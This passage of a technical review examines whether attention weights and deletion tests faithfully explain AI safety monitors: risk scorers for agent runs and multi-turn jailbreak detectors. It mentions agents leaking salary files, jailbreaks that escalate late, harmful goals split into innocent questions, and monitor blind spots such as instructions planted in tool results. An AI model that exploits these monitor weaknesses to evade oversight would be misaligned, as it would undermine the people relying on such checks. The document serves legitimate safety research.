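| Persuasion for Good | One person asks another to give to charity; the other declines | 1,017 | 21 | 9.0% | 59% |
| AppWorld | An agent writes code to operate simulated apps; it does not complete the task | 4,725 | 26 | 11.3% | 63% |
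| ALFWorld | An agent does household tasks in a text world; it does not complete the task | 11,481 | 44 | 9.5% | 69% |

None of these labels is about safety. The office agent that sent the salaries to a contractor finished a task, so a monitor trained on unfinished tasks might give its run a low risk score.

For each turn, a frozen sentence encoder produces an embedding of 1,024 numbers from the turn and up to 20 turns of context. Two small networks then read the embedding together with the time, which is the turn's number divided by a fixed length that about 90% of runs do not exceed. One network gives the turn a risk score $s_k$ between 0 and 1. The other gives it a raw attention value, and the usual exponentials turn the raw values into weights $a_k$ that sum to one. The prediction for the run is

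$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k s_k .$$

This is conjunctive pooling, the design that recovered single digits best in Jang and Kwon's comparison with attention and additive pooling. It is also suitable for display because the contributions $a_k s_k$ add up to the predicted probability. In a run with a prediction of 0.03, the contributions are all tiny, whereas the attention weights still add up to one. The removal formula applies to $r$ directly because no sigmoid follows the sum.

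The monitor does not use $r$ to raise the alarm, because computing the weights requires every turn of the run and the monitor has to work before the run is over. Baidya and colleagues therefore train another network to predict each turn's final weight from the turns so far. The monitor multiplies the predicted weight by the turn's score and keeps the ten largest products to date, sorted by size. A last network combines these ten numbers with the time and with a prefix score, a separate estimate of failure based only on the latest embedding and the time.

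A high prefix score can set off the alarm at turn 8 even if turn 30 ends up with the largest weight. The sorted list also drops the turn numbers, so the last network's input doesn't include which turns the ten values came from. Displaying the weights next to an alert explains $r$, but the alert also depends on other things.

The full system replaces the fixed alarm threshold with a learned rule for when to stop and warn, which takes the latest embedding as a direct input. Baidya and colleagues measure performance by hypervolume, which is higher for accurate, early alerts and would be 1 for perfect accuracy at the very start of a run. Without the embedding, hypervolume fell from 0.584 to 0.411 on BETOLD but only from 0.734 to 0.731 on the customer-support chats. The decision therefore seems to bypass the turn weights much more on some datasets than on others.

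### Concentrated contributions

Baidya and colleagues ranked each run's contributions by size and found that the ten largest made up more than 90% of the total on every dataset. They used this result to justify keeping only ten values, but cautioned that it describes the learned representation, "not ground-truth turn importance".

Ten turns also make up a larger share of some conversations than of others. In a customer-support chat of median length, they are 19% of the turns, so contributions are strongly concentrated if ten turns hold 90% of the total. In a charity dialogue of median length, ten turns are 48%, so they would hold nearly half the total even if every turn contributed equally.

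Even when one turn has nearly all the attention weight, the prediction may not depend on that turn. Suppose a run has five turns, each with a risk score of 0.9, and the last has a weight of 0.92 while the others have 0.02 each. The last turn supplies 92% of the total contribution. If we remove it, the other four get weights of 0.25 each and the prediction is still 0.9. This could easily happen here, because each embedding covers up to 20 earlier turns and may repeat their evidence.

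The time input is another reason for caution. A network that receives a run's progress as an input can learn to favour late turns regardless of their content, and late embeddings are likely to contain information about the outcome. Baidya and colleagues do not report results for the attention network without this input. A high attention weight near the end of a run could therefore reflect the turn's position as much as its content.

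Baidya and colleagues could have checked the learned weights against the language models' ratings, but they did not compare the two. They used the ratings to motivate the design and kept them out of training. The ratings covered 500 failed runs, and a human annotator who rated 50 runs without seeing them broadly agreed, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.74 depending on the dataset. The ratings and the weights are both sparse, and the evidence signal rises late, as the ratings do, but the two could still mark different turns. A median customer-support chat has about 14 turns after the average position of the first highly rated one. Two random sets of three turns from those 14 would have no turn in common 45% of the time.

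Even a close match would have shown only plausibility. The raters read each run in full and knew that it had failed, and Baidya and colleagues call the ratings descriptive rather than causal.

One of Baidya and colleagues' examples shows how hard it is to say which turn should get the weight. An ALFWorld agent has to put a soap bottle on a countertop. They attribute its failure to a loop in which it keeps trying to put the bottle on an occupied countertop. In the transcript, though, the agent tried at turn 6 to take a soap bottle from a cabinet that held only a candle, a bar of soap and a spray bottle. Nothing happened, and at turn 10 it reasoned as if it had the bottle. An annotator who accepted Baidya and colleagues' explanation would mark turn 11, where the agent tries to put the bottle down, while one who looked for the cause would mark an earlier turn.

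In other runs, the most predictive turn states the result. In their charity example, the person being asked says at turn 18 that they will donate nothing. That turn almost restates the label, so a model trained on complete dialogues would likely weight it heavily. But turn 18 doesn't explain why the persuasion failed. The same person had said at turn 12 that they were not comfortable donating, and the persuader kept pushing.

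### The turn evidence on its own

Baidya and colleagues also tested how well the monitor predicts failure from the turn evidence alone. They trained a small network to estimate the contributions accumulated so far, as one number, from the ten largest contributions and the time. In each test, the monitor raised an alert as soon as its score passed a threshold. The table gives the best accuracy over all thresholds, and the hypervolume for two of the three versions.

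| Dataset | Accuracy, prefix score alone | Accuracy, turn evidence alone | Accuracy, both | Hypervolume, turn evidence alone | Hypervolume, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | 0.695 | 0.890 | 0.813 | 0.574 | 0.698 |
| BETOLD | 0.689 | 0.811 | 0.797 | 0.118 | 0.511 |
| Persuasion for Good | 0.647 | 0.745 | 0.676 | 0.613 | 0.675 |
| AppWorld | 0.748 | 0.793 | 0.768 | 0.671 | 0.712 |
| ALFWorld | 0.925 | 0.964 | 0.946 | 0.689 | 0.890 |

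The turn evidence was the most accurate signal on every dataset, though the charity test set has only 102 dialogues and its confidence intervals overlap. It was also slow to raise alerts. On BETOLD, a hypervolume of 0.118 means that alerts at the best accuracy came, on average, at least 85% of the way through the dialogue. Adding the prefix score made alerts earlier but less accurate.

So the contributions do carry information about the outcome. In most groups of prefixes with similar prefix scores, those with more turn evidence also went on to fail more often. But the accuracy gap exaggerates the value of the attention weights. An alert can't be withdrawn, so a score that fluctuates early in a run can cross the threshold by chance and cause a permanent false alarm. A score that stays low until late avoids this whether or not its weights are on the right turns.

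The comparison also can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the turn scores they multiply. Baidya and colleagues don't report a version retrained with uniform weights, which might have done nearly as well. Deleting the text of the top turns and rerunning the whole monitor would show whether its alerts depend on those turns.

### Finding the turns with a separate scorer

MTAG-Probe, a model by Subramanian and colleagues, uses attention pooling to decide whether a conversation is unsafe, but it locates the evidence with separate outputs rather than the attention weights. These outputs score each user turn and each word. The model learns them from labels for individual turns and spans of text, which the other systems here lack.

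Some of the conversations are attempts to talk a language model into harmful behaviour over several turns, and the rest are benign conversations for comparison. An encoder converts each turn separately into a vector, and a small transformer then updates each vector using information from the others. Attention pooling combines the results into one vector for the conversation, which the model uses to predict whether the conversation is unsafe. The turn scorer uses the same turn vectors before they are pooled.

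To label turns, Subramanian and colleagues start from an unsafe conversation and find the anchor, the first reply that a judge model scores as clearly unsafe. In the larger of their two collections, this means an unsafe score of at least 0.50 with confidence of at least 0.55. They select user turns near the anchor and earlier turns that may have contributed, and replace one of them with a neutral request, such as asking for a summary of the discussion so far. They then rerun the conversation with the other user turns unchanged, and the judge scores the new replies. A fall of at least 0.40 in the unsafe score makes the turn strong evidence, and a fall of 0.25 to 0.40 makes it weak evidence. They test shorter spans of text in the same way. Text whose replacement changes the score by less than 0.15 can serve as a negative example.

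They also rerun each original conversation before changing anything and discard the trial if the replies differ at all from the stored ones. Otherwise, random variation in the replies could look like an effect of the replacement.

These labels give information about the language model under attack, but no direct information about the detector. If replacing turn 4 makes the model refuse at turn 7, then turn 4 helped cause the unsafe reply, regardless of what the detector's score depends on. This is close to the third claim about a highlighted step, which concerns what happened in the world, but it is an approximation because a real attacker would change the later messages after a refusal.

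The labelling also bears on the assumption behind multiple instance learning. Of 1,217 unsafe conversations, 824 had at least one turn that passed the replacement test. In the other third, none of the turns that Subramanian and colleagues tested passed. They tested only a few turns in each conversation, so they may have missed some that would have passed. Some of these conversations may also have contained repeated or combined evidence. Others may never have been unsafe, since two annotators agreed on an unsafe outcome for only 42% of the test conversations in which no span of text had passed, compared with 84% of those with strong evidence. Even so, the result suggests that a good share of unsafe conversations may have no single turn that a highlight could correctly pick out.

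The separate scorer, trained on turn labels, reached an F1 of 63.6 out of 100 for finding the evidence turns. When Subramanian and colleagues instead asked the attacked language model to name the turns, its F1 was 35.6. A judge model reached 39.5. The judge often ranked a correct turn first. Its main weakness was naming evidence in 95% of conversations that had none, compared with 29% for the scorer.

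The paper does not compare the turn scorer with the attention weights of the model's own pooling layer. In one ablation, the model was trained only for detection. It detected unsafe conversations slightly better than the full model, but its F1 for turns fell to 6.8. That F1 measures the turn scorer, not the attention weights, and the scorer's output was close to arbitrary because it had received no training in this version. The pooling layer had learned its weights from the conversation labels, and they might have located the evidence much better or hardly at all.

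A more informative ablation removed the transformer that connects the turns. Detection improved, with average precision rising from 94.5 to 97.5, but the model got worse at locating turns, with F1 falling from 61.9 to 50.6, even though both versions used the same turn labels. Each version was trained only once and tested on 364 conversations for detection and 354 of those for turns.

Subramanian and colleagues also ranked user turns by how far the detector's own unsafe probability fell when each turn was masked. Two annotators had independently marked the essential turns in 117 conversations that they both considered unsafe. The turns with the largest falls included at least one essential turn from each annotator in 70.9% of these conversations. The separate scorer's picks did so in 99.1%, and the same number of randomly chosen turns did so in 34.8%.

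The 70.9% figure is relevant to attention weights because masking directly measures how much the detector depends on single turns. In about three in ten conversations, the turns that most affected the score did not include everything that at least one annotator considered essential. A highlight that accurately showed what drove the score would have looked wrong to that annotator. Part of the gap may be due to repeated evidence, which masking one turn at a time tends to miss.

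The separate scorer can mark only user turns, so in agent runs it would never highlight instructions planted in a web page or a tool result. It is also sensitive to wording. When Subramanian and colleagues paraphrased the user turns, F1 for turns fell from 61.9 to 46.9.

### Attention by position in a jailbreak detector

Hu and colleagues trained their detector on 98,626 conversations, each labelled as safe or as a jailbreak, in which a user manipulates the assistant into harmful output. They did not use labels for individual turns. The architecture includes an optional loss for single turns, but they set its weight to zero.

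An encoder reads up to 256 tokens of each turn separately and produces one vector for the turn and one for each token. Four more layers update the turn vectors with information from one another and from the tokens of every turn. A learned summary vector also passes through these layers and collects information from the whole conversation. Attention pooling then takes a weighted average of the turn vectors, which the model adds to the summary vector before the final linear scorer. Hu and colleagues say this pooling lets the model weight turns by their importance, for instance when later turns contain the attack.

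The detector reached an F1 of 0.94 on 14,038 test conversations, compared with 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7. Hu and colleagues recorded the attention from the summary vector in 500 jailbreaks and 500 safe conversations, and averaged it by turn position. In safe conversations, the first three turns received about 40% of the attention between turns. Attention was spread more evenly in jailbreaks, where turn 14 received 2.7 times as much as in safe conversations. For attention to tokens, the ratio of jailbreaks to safe conversations reached about 16 at turn 21, and the highest ratios were on user turns. Hu and colleagues conclude that the detector has learned to attend to escalation late in a conversation.

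These are not the pooling weights, which the paper does not plot. They are also averages, so they can't show whether the detector attended to the harmful request in any particular conversation. Differences in conversation length could also produce some of the pattern, because a conversation of eight turns can't have any attention at turn 14. If 40% of jailbreaks but only 10% of safe conversations lasted that long, and the average counted missing turns as zero, the ratio would be 4 even if the detector gave turn 14 the same attention in every conversation that reached it. Hu and colleagues don't say how they handled conversations that had already ended.

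How Hu and colleagues label and prepare conversations also affects what a highlight could mean. They label a training conversation a jailbreak if any assistant turn contains harmful content obtained by manipulation. This fits the standard assumption of multiple instance learning, with the assistant's turns as the items that can be positive. At test time, however, they drop the last assistant turn so that the verdict depends only on what came before it. If the harmful content appears only in that turn, the input lacks the turn that justifies the label, and the detector has to rely on the requests that led up to it. This may be why the ratios were highest at user turns.

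They compared the full model with one that takes a plain mean of the turn vectors. With the plain mean, recall of jailbreaks fell from 92.1% to 75.6% and false alarms rose from 2.8% to 4.6%, which they attribute to the mean diluting localised signals. But the plain version lacks both the attention pooling and all four layers. When they removed only the attention to tokens, recall was still 90.8%, so most of the gain seems to come from the exchange between turns. No variant removes only the attention pooling. The model may hardly use it, since the score can also draw on the summary vector, and in that case the pooling weights would explain very little.

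Hu and colleagues already have conversations that could test the weights. Their training set includes 903 in which a single hostile turn sits at a random late position in an otherwise harmless conversation, and the test set contains more. Whoever builds such a conversation knows where the hostile turn is, so it would be simple to check how often the largest pooling weight falls on it. A good result would apply only to that kind of attack. The training set also has 2,095 conversations that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking questions, where no single turn would be the right answer.

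### Compressing a run into a few vectors

Hong and colleagues also train on one label per agent run, but *TRACE* has no single set of weights over steps. A language model called the Compressor takes the transcript followed by 16 learned query vectors as input. Its internal states at those 16 positions are a compressed record of the run. A second language model, the Reader, receives the full transcript followed by this record, and a linear scorer turns the Reader's final state into a risk probability.

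*TRACE* had the highest accuracy on all three agent-safety benchmarks with each of the four language models tested. On another benchmark, its safety rate fell from 79% to 76% as conversations got longer, while the rate for MAGE, which updates a running memory at each step, fell from 78% to 55%.

Hong and colleagues say their attention pictures suggest that the compressed record helps the Reader focus on the risky segments, and they treat the pictures and case studies as qualitative support. The Reader processes text from left to right, so each token can draw only on earlier ones. Because the compressed record comes after the transcript, it can change only what the last few positions before the verdict take from the transcript, not how the Reader represents the transcript itself. Each of those positions has its own attention weights in every layer, so any picture has to select some weights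 or average them, and another choice could highlight a different segment.

The paper includes two controls on the compressed record, swapping it between runs and shuffling its tokens. In a swap, the Reader would receive the office agent's transcript with the record from a harmless run. If the risk score fell, the Reader must have been using information specific to the original run. If the score stayed the same, the verdict came from the transcript, and the record helped at most in a way that any run's record would. A shuffle reorders the tokens without changing their content, so it can show whether their order matters.

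Swapping the record replaces everything the Compressor took from the run, so the score could fall because the record contained the wrong address or the harmless administrator command. A test of the highlighted segment would have to change only that segment.

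## Deleting, masking and replacing the highlighted steps

A developer can test whether a risk score depends on a highlighted step by removing the step from the run and scoring the run again. This deletion test takes little compute for agents, since testing every step of a 24-step run once requires only 24 extra scorings. It is harder to decide what to compare the new score with and what should count as removing a step.

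### The procedure and its controls

For each run that the model classifies as risky, the developer ranks the steps by attention weight, removes the top $k$, scores the remaining steps and records how far the score fell. Trying several values of $k$, such as 1, 2, 3 and 5, helps in case more than one step contains the same evidence.

Removing almost any step changes the score a little, so the fall from removing the $k$ highlighted steps needs a control. The simplest control is to remove $k$ random steps and repeat this many times. For $k=1$, the developer can remove each step in turn and see where the highlighted step ranks by how far the score falls. In runs of 24 steps, uninformative weights would highlight the step with the largest fall about 4% of the time.

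Random steps are a lenient control, because highlighted steps may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to danger. They may come late in the run, when the outcome is visible, or contain a long tool result that makes up much of the text. A stricter control is a nearby step in the same run, of similar length but without a large weight. If removing it lowers the score as much as removing the highlighted step, the weights add nothing to what position and length predict.

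The developer should also remove the same number of steps in order of contribution. Serrano and Smith's results on sentences suggest that this order will often lower the score faster. If it does, the display should show contributions.

Safe runs need to be analyzed separately. In a safe run, the highlighted step may be one that lowered the risk score, such as a request for confirmation, so removing it should raise the score. In an average over all runs, these rises would cancel the falls in risky runs.

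### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two standard measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which annotators marked the passages that support each label. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its own verdict on run $x$, and let $R$ be the highlighted steps. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R),$$

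where $x \setminus R$ is the run without the highlighted steps and $p(R)$ is the probability from those steps alone. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because the verdict weakens without it. It should have low sufficiency, because the highlighted steps alone give nearly the same verdict.

The earlier run of four steps had weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, readouts of 1, 4, −2 and 0, and a risk probability of 0.80. Masking steps in the pool gives these values:

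| Highlight | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, largest weight | 0.88 | −0.08 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Step 2, largest contribution | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.98 | −0.18 |

Step 1 looks acceptable on sufficiency because the model still classifies the run as risky from that step alone. But its comprehensiveness is negative, which means that deleting it raises the risk score. A developer who reported only sufficiency for single steps would not be testing the attention weights, because a lone step always gets a weight of 1.

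DeYoung and colleagues averaged each measure over removals of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They applied the measures to classifiers that use learned attention to pool word vectors from a recurrent encoder. The table compares attention with gradients, random rankings and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's predictions on many altered copies of a text. They measured agreement with the annotators as the area under the precision-recall curve.

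| Dataset | Agreement, attention | Agreement, random | Compr., attention | Compr., gradients | Compr., LIME | Compr., random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.014 | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
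| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Attention clearly beat the random ranking on comprehensiveness only for film reviews. On Evidence Inference and BoolQ, whose texts run to thousands of words, attention rankings matched the annotators' choices far better than chance, yet deleting the highest-ranked words barely changed the classifiers' output. The classifiers for those two datasets were poor, with F1 scores of 0.43 and 0.47, and a classifier that barely responds to its text will show small effects for any ranking. LIME has an advantage in this comparison because, like the test, it directly measures the effect of altering the text.

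### Five ways to take a step out

The formulas leave open how to remove a step. Each method answers a slightly different question.

| Method | Question it answers | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the step in the pool and rescale the other weights | Does the score depend on this step's embedding? | Traces of the step in later embeddings |
| Set the embedding to zero and keep the weights | How large is the step's contribution? | The same traces |
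| Set the embedding to an average one and keep the weights | How far does the step move the score compared with a typical step? | The same traces |
| Delete the text and encode the run again | What score does the model give to a record without this step? | Later steps that quote it or follow from it |
| Put a harmless step in its place and encode the run again | What score does the model give if the record shows an ordinary action here? | The same later steps |

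The removal formula predicts the result of the first method when the scorer is linear. Replacing a step's embedding with the zero vector gives a result that depends on the readouts' arbitrary zero point. Replacing it with the average embedding avoids this problem because the score falls by $a_k(s_k - \bar{s})$, where $\bar{s}$ is the readout of the average embedding, and this amount stays the same when every readout shifts equally.

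The three methods that change only embeddings suit a model with a sentence encoder. If the encoder is a language model, they leave information about the highlighted step in later embeddings. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), which looks for faulty steps without step labels, uses a typical set-up in which the language model reads the task description and all earlier steps before each step it scores.

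Encoding the run again removes those traces, but the text of later steps remains. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the effects of an early step spread through an agent's later interactions. If the developer deletes the office agent's step 2, step 4 still emails the file to Dana Webb. The score may hardly change, because her name is still in the text. Blanking out the name and address wherever they occur would test whether the score depends on that information. To test what caused the harm, the developer could let the agent continue from a corrected step 2 and compare the new run with the original.

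*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* limits the input to 8,192 tokens and drops the oldest steps when a run is too long. Deleting a long step from a shortened input can bring an older step back in, so the new score reflects both the deletion and the returned step. Replacing the step with text of the same length avoids this.

Replacement also keeps the run readable. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compares fluent replacement text with erasing words, overwriting them with a neutral symbol, and hiding them from the model's attention. For a general-purpose language model not fine-tuned for the task, fluent replacements stayed within the range of normal inputs, while the other three methods often fell outside it. The result of a replacement test depends on the replacement chosen, so a developer should try several harmless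 steps and average the results.

Developers can use the same idea to test whether a missing step raised the score, which they can't do by deleting steps. If an agent transfers money without confirming the account, the developer can insert a confirmation before the transfer and see whether the score falls.

### How much the replacement matters

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured the effect of this choice on a model that sorts breast MRI scans into healthy, benign and malignant. They ranked patches of each scan with several explanation methods, then removed them in that order in four different ways. The first two painted the patches black or white, using values outside the range of any test scan. The third filled them with the darkest value in the scan, and the fourth hid them from the model's attention so that they played no part in the calculation.

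The table shows the area under the curve of the model's confidence as patches are removed. A lower value means confidence fell faster, so the ranking was better. The four named methods all use gradients for a particular class.

| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Hidden from attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
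| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

All four methods easily beat a random order when patches are hidden, but none does much better than random when patches are replaced with black, and HiResCAM appears slightly worse. The black patches seem to disturb the model so much that its confidence collapses regardless of which patches are replaced first. Poolpol and colleagues say that fixed-value replacement in general makes methods look close to random, but their figures for white patches, and even more so for the darkest value, clearly separate the best methods from chance. The switch in first place between Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout matters less because their confidence intervals overlap throughout.

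Poolpol and colleagues tested plain attention only by hiding patches, where a lower score is better. The last layer's attention weights scored 0.407, well ahead of the random baseline's 0.512 but behind the best gradient methods. Those methods produce a separate map for each class, whereas attention has one set of weights for all classes. When the gradient maps were averaged over the classes, Grad-CAM's score worsened to 0.475 and Gradient Attention Rollout's to 0.409, which shows that most of their lead over attention had come from using class-specific maps.

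The study tested a model on 116 scans, and the model classified only 57% of them correctly, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for other models. The warning about replacements applies more widely. A zero vector, or a placeholder such as "step removed", may be as unlike a risk model's training data as a black patch was unlike this model's.

### Damaged runs and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with a constant colour. The accuracy of a classifier trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier, trained on photographs altered in the same way, reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the unfamiliar input rather than from lost information.

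A transcript with a missing step can be unfamiliar to the model too. Without step 2, the office agent emails a file to an address that nothing earlier in the transcript mentions, and the model may never have been trained on such a run. If the score changes, the gap itself may be the reason.

Hooker and colleagues propose a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It removes the top-ranked inputs from every training and test example, trains a new model from scratch, and measures how much accuracy the new model loses. They checked it on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 useless features (75% of the total)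 and started on the informative ones.

However, retraining produces a different model from the one that gave the explanation, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a risk model relies on administrator commands, but misdirected emails in the same runs would predict the labels equally well. If the developer removes the commands and retrains, the new model can learn from the emails and stay accurate. ROAR would then make the commands look unimportant, although they drove every score of the original model. According to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021), ROAR can also judge only large sets of explanations together, so it cannot check the highlight for one run.

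The gaps left by removed steps can also reveal the label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape of the removed region in an image strongly affects the results, regardless of what the removed pixels contained. If a risk model's attention weights peak late in risky runs and early in safe ones, a retrained model could predict the label from where the gap is. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids this by choosing what to remove independently of the image and its label.

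Song, Cha and Seo (2023) raise a more basic objection in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They blurred the importance maps of several methods before running ROAR. Blurring uses no information about the model, so it cannot make a map more faithful. Yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 with the variant that Rong and colleagues designed to fix ROAR.

The reason seems to be that blurred maps highlight connected patches of pixels, and removing these destroys more of the picture. On a set of bird photographs, a model retrained after half the pixels were removed at random reached 71% accuracy, compared with 28% when one random rectangle of the same size was removed. Neighbouring steps of an agent run may similarly form a complete episode, such as a login, a download and an upload. If the highlighted steps are neighbours, the randomly chosen control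 steps should be neighbours too.

Song and colleagues also prove that a fixed rule can score better on ROAR than a map that truly reflects the model. In their example, the label equals the first of two features, so always removing the first feature gives a perfect ROAR result without using any model. Because an agent's closing message often states the outcome, a rule that always removes the last step could also do very well and is a useful extra control.

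### Preparing the model for missing steps

Hase and colleagues object to unfamiliar inputs for a different reason. They argue that, for a given trained model, removing part of the input is clearly what changed the score. But the model learned nothing from its data about inputs with parts missing, so its response depends partly on its random starting values, whereas people who read a highlight expect it to reflect what the model learned.

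Their remedy is to include texts with missing words in the original training. Each batch contains every text twice, once intact and once with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words kept, and both copies have the same label. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and the models became much more robust to missing words. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports a similar method for the language model RoBERTa with no loss of performance on 16 datasets. The developer can then run deletion tests on the model in use itself.

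The proportion of steps kept in training would have to change for agent runs. If one step makes a run risky and training keeps 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the steps equally often, about 79% of the shortened risky runs will lack the dangerous step. The model would mostly learn how often runs are risky when the remaining steps show no sign of risk. Removing one to five steps at a time would match the test better and leave most of the evidence in place.

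A developer can also check the test before trusting it. *F-Fidelity* (2024) adds increasing amounts of random noise to an explanation method's output, so the correct order of the versions, from best to worst, is known in advance. A good test should rank them in that order. For a risk model, the developer could rank the steps by their measured single-step effects, shuffle a tenth of the ranking, then a third, then all of it, and see whether comprehensiveness falls each time.

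### Scores near the ceiling, copies and pairs

When the model is very confident, removing a step can change the probability very little even if it has a large effect on the pre-sigmoid score. Suppose removing a step lowers that score by 3. If the score was 6.9, the risk probability falls from 0.999 to 0.980, and comprehensiveness is only 0.02. If the score was 1.4, the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.17. Because the step has the same effect on the pre-sigmoid score in both runs, developers should also report the fall in that score.

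The developer has to remove more when evidence is repeated than when there is a single decisive clue. Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy may not drop until a complete set of redundant features is gone, and this probably also explains why deletions had small effects on the tissue slides. For an agent run, the developer can search for every step that contains the same file name, address or command and remove those steps together. Measuring sufficiency also helps, as it did on those slides.

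Deleting one step at a time also misleads when two steps are dangerous only together. For example, a run might contain the genome request (step A) and the resistance query (step B), scored by a model that uses context to recognise the combination. The first row of the table gives invented scores for this run, before the sigmoid. The other rows show a run in which either of two steps is enough for a high score, and one in which each step adds 2 regardless of the other.

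| How the steps matter | Full run | Without A | Without B | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only together | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Either is enough | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 | −4 |
| Separately | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the first row, deleting only the resistance query lowers the score by 4. A display of single-step effects would present the query as dangerous by itself. In the second row, the same test suggests that neither step matters. Deleting both steps gives −1 in every row, so the pair result also needs the single ones beside it. The last column combines them:

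$$I_{AB} = S - S_{-A} - S_{-B} + S_{-AB} .$$

A positive interaction means the steps raise the score more together than separately, and a negative one means they duplicate each other. Rescaling the attention weights alone can produce an interaction, so the developer should compare the value with those of unrelated pairs of steps from the same run.

A run of 24 steps has 276 pairs, and testing them all is still practical. It has 2,024 groups of three, and testing all of those is practical for a few important runs at most. Testing only pairs that include a highlighted step would take fewer tests, but it would miss combinations in which neither step has a large weight.

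### When training makes the highlight look right

A developer who has labels for some steps might train the attention weights to fall on those steps. *CanopyFormer* (Fernando, Ginige and colleagues, 2026) does the equivalent for a network that marks forest in aerial photographs, adding a loss that pulls the network's attention map towards the true forest area. The share of the forest that the map covered rose from 0.033 to 0.748, while the quality of the forest outlines fell slightly, from 0.874 to 0.858 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

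They then divided each of 766 test images into 64 patches and replaced some of them with a flat colour or a blurred copy. Deleting the quarter of patches with the most attention lowered the forest score by 12.1%, while deleting a random quarter lowered it by 33.0%. Removing patches in order of attention lowered the score less than any other order tested, at every amount and with both replacements. In the ordinary network, attention had done about as well as chance, so the extra training made the map far more plausible without making it more faithful.

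Because the training pulls attention onto forest, Fernando and colleagues also ran a control in which they deleted patches in order of how much forest each contained. Deleting patches by attention had to beat this control to show that attention tracked what the network relied on, but it did worse. A risk model with trained attention weights would need a similar control, such as deleting the labelled steps.

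The paper suggests, without testing it, that the attention map covers the interior of the canopy, where neighbouring patches support the same prediction. The layout of the patches may also have affected the result. Sixteen scattered patches border more intact forest than sixteen in a block, and a blurred piece of even canopy may still look like forest. The test used one training run of each network, and its attention map comes from the last stage of a larger transformer rather than from a pooling layer. The same outcome is still possible with attention pooling, because training could put most of the weight on a labelled step whose readout is close to the average of the others.

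### Fitting attention to measured deletion effects

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, train on the deletion effects themselves. Their method, AT2, estimates which parts of a prompt influenced a language model's answer. Such a model has many attention heads, each with its own weights over the text, and some heads are much more informative than others. AT2 gives part $i$ of the prompt the score

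$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h} A_{\ell h}(i) ,$$

where $A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to that part while the model writes the answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is a learned coefficient for the head.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hide each part of a prompt with probability one half and record the probability that the model still gives the same answer. They convert that probability to log-odds, the scale of a risk score before its sigmoid. They adjust the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining parts and the measured log-odds, and reuse the same coefficients for every later prompt. A hidden part is invisible in every layer, so no information from it reaches later tokens, just as when a developer encodes a run again without a step.

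AT2 was tested on three language models, with documents in the prompt and with the model's own written reasoning. The two measures were the fall in the answer's log-probability after the five highest-scoring parts were removed, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals. On both, AT2 did better than gradients and a plain average of attention over all heads, which worked badly for Phi-3.5-mini. It did about as well as a linear model fitted separately for each example, using many removals. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned on the task.

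Learning AT2's coefficients took 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the language model. After that, scoring a new example took less than half the time of one run. Removing each step in turn from a 24-step transcript takes 24 runs, so 64,000 runs would be enough to test about 2,700 such transcripts directly. AT2 makes sense for someone who has to explain many more transcripts than that, or who needs an explanation immediately.

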